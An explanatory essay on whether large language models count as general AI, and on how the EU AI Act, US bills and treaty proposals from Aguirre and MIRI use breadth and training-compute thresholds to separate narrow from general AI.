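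LLMs also start from one task, predicting text, but people use them for thousands. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in a 2023 essay that the best LLMs were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise their case, LLMs could discuss many topics, do many kinds of tasks, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and learn new tasks from few or no examples. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the essay's recommendation to judge general intelligence on a "multidimensional scorecard" rather than with a yes or no.

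Agüera y Arcas gave Musser a further argument in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. He accepts that developers train LLMs on a specific task, just as they do chess engines, but he thinks this task is special because a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict text well. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he says LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

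Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential to AGI but think adequate performance is too. A model that can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough for them. This was a reasonable objection to the models of 2023, but it weakens as models improve, because Morris and colleagues already accept that the models are broad.

In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel called LLMs "closed-scope" systems. He argued that they seem general because their scope is broader than any individual human mind's, but that it is still limited to the kinds of tasks people have already put on the internet. People keep inventing new kinds of tasks, and a century ago nobody knew how to do many of the things the internet now covers. Goertzel has since tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and still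 lacked a creative spark.

Recent work in mathematics makes the idea of a closed scope harder to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The model could not have copied the solution from the internet because the problem was still open. Goertzel could reply that proving a new theorem is still a familiar kind of task, and that inventing a new kind of task would be different. But most people never invent one either, so this is a demanding test of generality.

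Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the way LLMs learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. His objection, which resembles Chollet's view, is a good reason to doubt that LLMs learn efficiently, but a system that learns inefficiently can still acquire a wide range of abilities.

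The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that human intelligence is specialised, so it makes little sense to call human-level AI "general". In 2023 he also called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Chollet makes a similar point about human intelligence by comparing it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but cannot survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

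Most definitions of AGI use the range of human abilities as the standard for generality. If "general" meant able to do every possible task, humans and LLMs would both be narrow, and the term "narrow" would no longer distinguish anything. By the human standard, today's LLMs are clearly not narrow, since they perform well in many unrelated domains. Whether they are broad enough to be AGI depends on which human abilities count and how well a system must match them.

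### GPT-6 Astra and the tests

After the release of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed.

The result that bears most directly on Chollet's objection is from ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the benchmark he introduced in 2019. It puts a system in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, where the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the software that the testers use for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This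 is strong evidence that Astra can handle new tasks of this kind, but the scores don't measure how much training it needed beforehand, which is Bach's complaint.

Its other results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a computer-use test and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The combined abilities of several systems also don't show how broad any one of them is. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger internal model, while Astra formalised and verified it.

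Nobody had tried Astra directly on some of the other tests that the AGI Society lists. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim that it was AGI. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggests that the "G" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

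Astra's two ARC scores show that a model's apparent breadth can depend on the software around it. It can also depend on other programs, since LLMs can call on these to make up for their weak spots, as Musser notes. If an LLM designed a new protein but used AlphaFold to predict its shape, testers would find the two together broader than the LLM alone, even though AlphaFold is a narrow system.

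## How do laws and policy proposals use the distinction?

US policy documents of the 2010s defined narrow AI by giving examples. This worked well enough because being listed had no consequences for anyone. Later laws and proposals create duties or bans, so they need a clearer boundary, and few define it by breadth alone.

### Definitions by example

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, described narrow AI as AI for particular areas of application, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It described general AI as a "notional future AI system" that would seem at least as intelligent as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council thought general AI was at least decades away.

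The council used the distinction mainly to set general AI aside. It concluded that worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified. In either case, the council said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for some research on the longer term. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, by contrast, had used the distinction to argue that AGI needed special attention.

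In December 2017, three US senators introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, which would have set up a committee to advise the government on both narrow AI and AGI. They reused the council's four examples of narrow AI but changed its 2016 definition of AGI to require that a system match people in "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". A machine that could do any intellectual job but had no social skills would have met the 2016 definition but not this one. The bill died in committee.

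Neither definition would help much in classifying an LLM. An LLM can translate, which is on both lists, but it can also do many things that are on neither. The senators allowed the advisory committee to revise the definitions.

### Narrow AI at the frontier

By 2023, governments were less willing to treat narrow AI as safe. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement about AI risk. It places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which includes highly capable general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology,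 where a specialised system could be dangerous.

The declaration is not binding and has no test for deciding which narrow systems belong at the frontier. It is hard to see how such a test would work, since a chatbot and a model that designs proteins share few tasks on which to compare them.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover general models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before LLM chatbots were widely used. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. The final law, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Annex III lists purposes that make a system high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, marking students' work and judging whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these systems must, among other things,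 manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

Rules based on intended purpose work well for a product with one use, but badly for an LLM, whose provider may not know whether a customer will use it to write a poem or to assess a loan application. According to European Sources Online, the member states' governments adopted their position on the proposal in December 2022, the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and they reached a deal in December 2023. During this process they added rules for general-purpose AI.

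The EU AI Act regulates models as well as the systems that companies build with them. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other systems. This excludes models still in research or development. A model can meet the definition without being an AGI, because a wide range of tasks can be much smaller than the range humans can perform.

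The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as a significant shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but questions whether the rules are enforceable and will stay up to date.

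### The compute and output tests

The definition does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials decided that listing the necessary tasks was not feasible. They chose two tests that a company can apply more easily, and a model that passes both will normally count as general-purpose:

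- **Compute:** the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train the model. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.
- **Output:** the model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

A common rule of thumb shows what the first number means. Training an LLM takes about six operations for each of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens:

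$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{23}$$

The European Commission uses the output test because language models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Agüera y Arcas similarly argues that language is a special task.

The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and their own examples show why. Each of these imaginary models took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold:

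- A model that only plays chess or video games fails the output test, and its narrow range of tasks confirms that it is not general-purpose.
- A weather model is not general-purpose for the same reasons.
- A model that only transcribes speech passes both tests, since it produces text. It still does not count, because transcription is all it does well.
- A model that writes music from prompts and lyrics also passes both tests and does not count.

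Conversely, a model that fails the tests can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The classification depends on breadth, and the tests are a quick way to estimate it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Under a separate threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which its developer must then assess and reduce. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed this 2023 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

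The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

### A chess engine and a CV sorter

The Act uses the word "narrow" to describe a task rather than a kind of AI. Under Article 6(3), a system with a purpose listed in Annex III can avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. One is that it performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as turning unstructured data into structured data or sorting documents into categories. The others cover systems that improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for a human assessment.

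The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The 2026 amendments simplified registration but kept the requirement. The Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

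The table applies these rules to four products. CVs are a useful example because the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use.

| Product | General-purpose model inside? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess engine sold as a game | No | No |
| The same engine, sold to employers to rank applicants by how well they play | No | Yes |
| An LLM tool that only puts CVs into a standard format | Yes | Probably not, because the task is procedural |
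| An LLM tool that ranks applicants by their CVs | Yes | Yes |

The two chess products have the same breadth and performance, but only the second helps to decide who gets a job. The two CV tools may contain the same LLM, and they too differ in what their makers sell them for. An employer could not make the ranking tool exempt by having a manager approve each decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final decision.

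Two companies would have duties for the last product. The LLM's developer has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, and the company that sells the ranking tool has to follow the rules for high-risk systems. If the second company trains the LLM further on CVs, it usually does not become responsible for the model as well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes responsible only if the extra training takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

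An employer might also skip the special tool and ask an ordinary chatbot to rank the CVs, a use the chatbot's provider may never have intended. The Act treats whoever gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider, so the employer could take on a provider's duties even though it didn't build the chatbot.

The ranking tool does a narrow task, although what it contains is broad. It is high-risk under the law, so a tool with a narrow task is not necessarily low-risk.

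Recent US proposals focus on advanced models instead of particular uses. "The strongest AI bills yet" (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three bills, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers depend on what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, which is closer to the Bletchley approach than to a distinction between narrow and general AI.

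### Keeping the tools and stopping short of AGI

Some people who think AGI or superintelligence would be too dangerous want governments to prevent it but allow specialised tools, their favourite example being AlphaFold. This is the most important use of the distinction, because it would determine what people may build.

In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is very capable at its task but has little autonomy or generality, while a self-driving car is autonomous but not general. Aguirre proposes stricter regulation for systems that have more of these properties, with the heaviest rules and legal liability for systems that are strong in all three.

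He would also limit computing power to 10²⁷ FLOP for any training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for any running system. The second limit is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Countries could agree to raise the limits later.

MIRI's proposal is stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. An international body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

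| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring, under MIRI's draft |
| 10²³ | Normally general-purpose in the EU, if the model also passes the output test |
| 10²⁴ | Ban, under MIRI's draft |
| 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk in the EU, if the model is general-purpose |
| 10²⁷ | Ban, under Aguirre's proposal |

Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so Aguirre's limit would allow someone to train a model like it again, but MIRI's draft would not.

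The two proposals also differ on breadth, which is one of the properties regulators would assess under Aguirre's proposal, while MIRI's basic rule doesn't depend on it. Under MIRI's rule, a small LLM that can do many things could be legal, while a huge model that only plays chess would need an exception. This looks odd if the aim is to keep narrow AI, but inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing a training run needs, whereas rival governments could argue for years about whether a model was general. The European Commission chose a compute test for a similar reason.

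### Would it work?

Critics can point out that narrow tools may be dangerous too. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described one case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company had software that designed possible medicines and penalised molecules likely to be toxic. As an experiment, they made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

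Supporters of the strategy can reply that they mainly want to prevent a different disaster, in which people lose control of an AI system. The drug software had no plans of its own, and somebody would still have had to make the poison. This reply is fair, but it means that governments would need other rules against the misuse of narrow tools, and that no tool should be exempt from them just because it is narrow. Aguirre's proposal allows for this, since his lower tiers still have safety requirements that depend on the risk.

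A harder problem is that people might assemble broad abilities from narrow parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate, another might write software and a third might test it. Others would develop new services. If customers wanted translation into a language that no service covered, these could collect the data, train a translator and check its work. Together, the services could eventually do anything an AGI could do, although no single service would be an AGI.

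The 2016 White House report had called something like this infeasible, because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. Drexler answered that AI could automate the work of developing those methods.

Drexler meant this to be reassuring. If people can get the benefits of superintelligence from services, they have less reason to build a single powerful agent with its own goals. Services can also check one another, and people can decide what to ask of them. On this view, his argument supports keeping narrow tools.

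But it also shows that a ban on general models might not prevent general systems. Somebody could write a program that chooses goals and calls whatever services it needs, and the result might be as hard to control as an AGI. The best response is to apply the rules to the whole system. Aguirre's three properties can describe a collection of programs as easily as a single model, and his limit on running speed would restrict a very large collection. MIRI's limit on training would not catch a collection of small models, so its draft depends more on controlling chips and research. Either way, inspectors would have to examine how companies connect their tools, which is much harder than checking the size of each one.

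The strategy may also be expensive. A company can use one LLM to translate letters, answer customers and summarise contracts, and millions of users share the cost of training it. Specialised models do not always perform better, either. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a large collection of financial documents, but when Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested general models on financial text, GPT-4 beat it on several tasks. Smaller models trained for a single task still did best on some. If general models are cheaper and better, companies and countries will be tempted to break any agreement that forbids them.

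Supporters can reply that they do not want to abolish the general models people already have. MIRI's draft is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, and Aguirre set his limit above the models of early 2025. Companies could keep building narrow products, such as the CV sorter, on LLMs. People would give up the benefits of stronger general models, and nobody knows how large those would be. AlphaFold shows that a specialised tool can solve an important scientific problem, but its developers knew exactly which problem they wanted to solve and had plenty of data on known protein structures. For problems without those advantages, a narrow substitute may be much harder to build.
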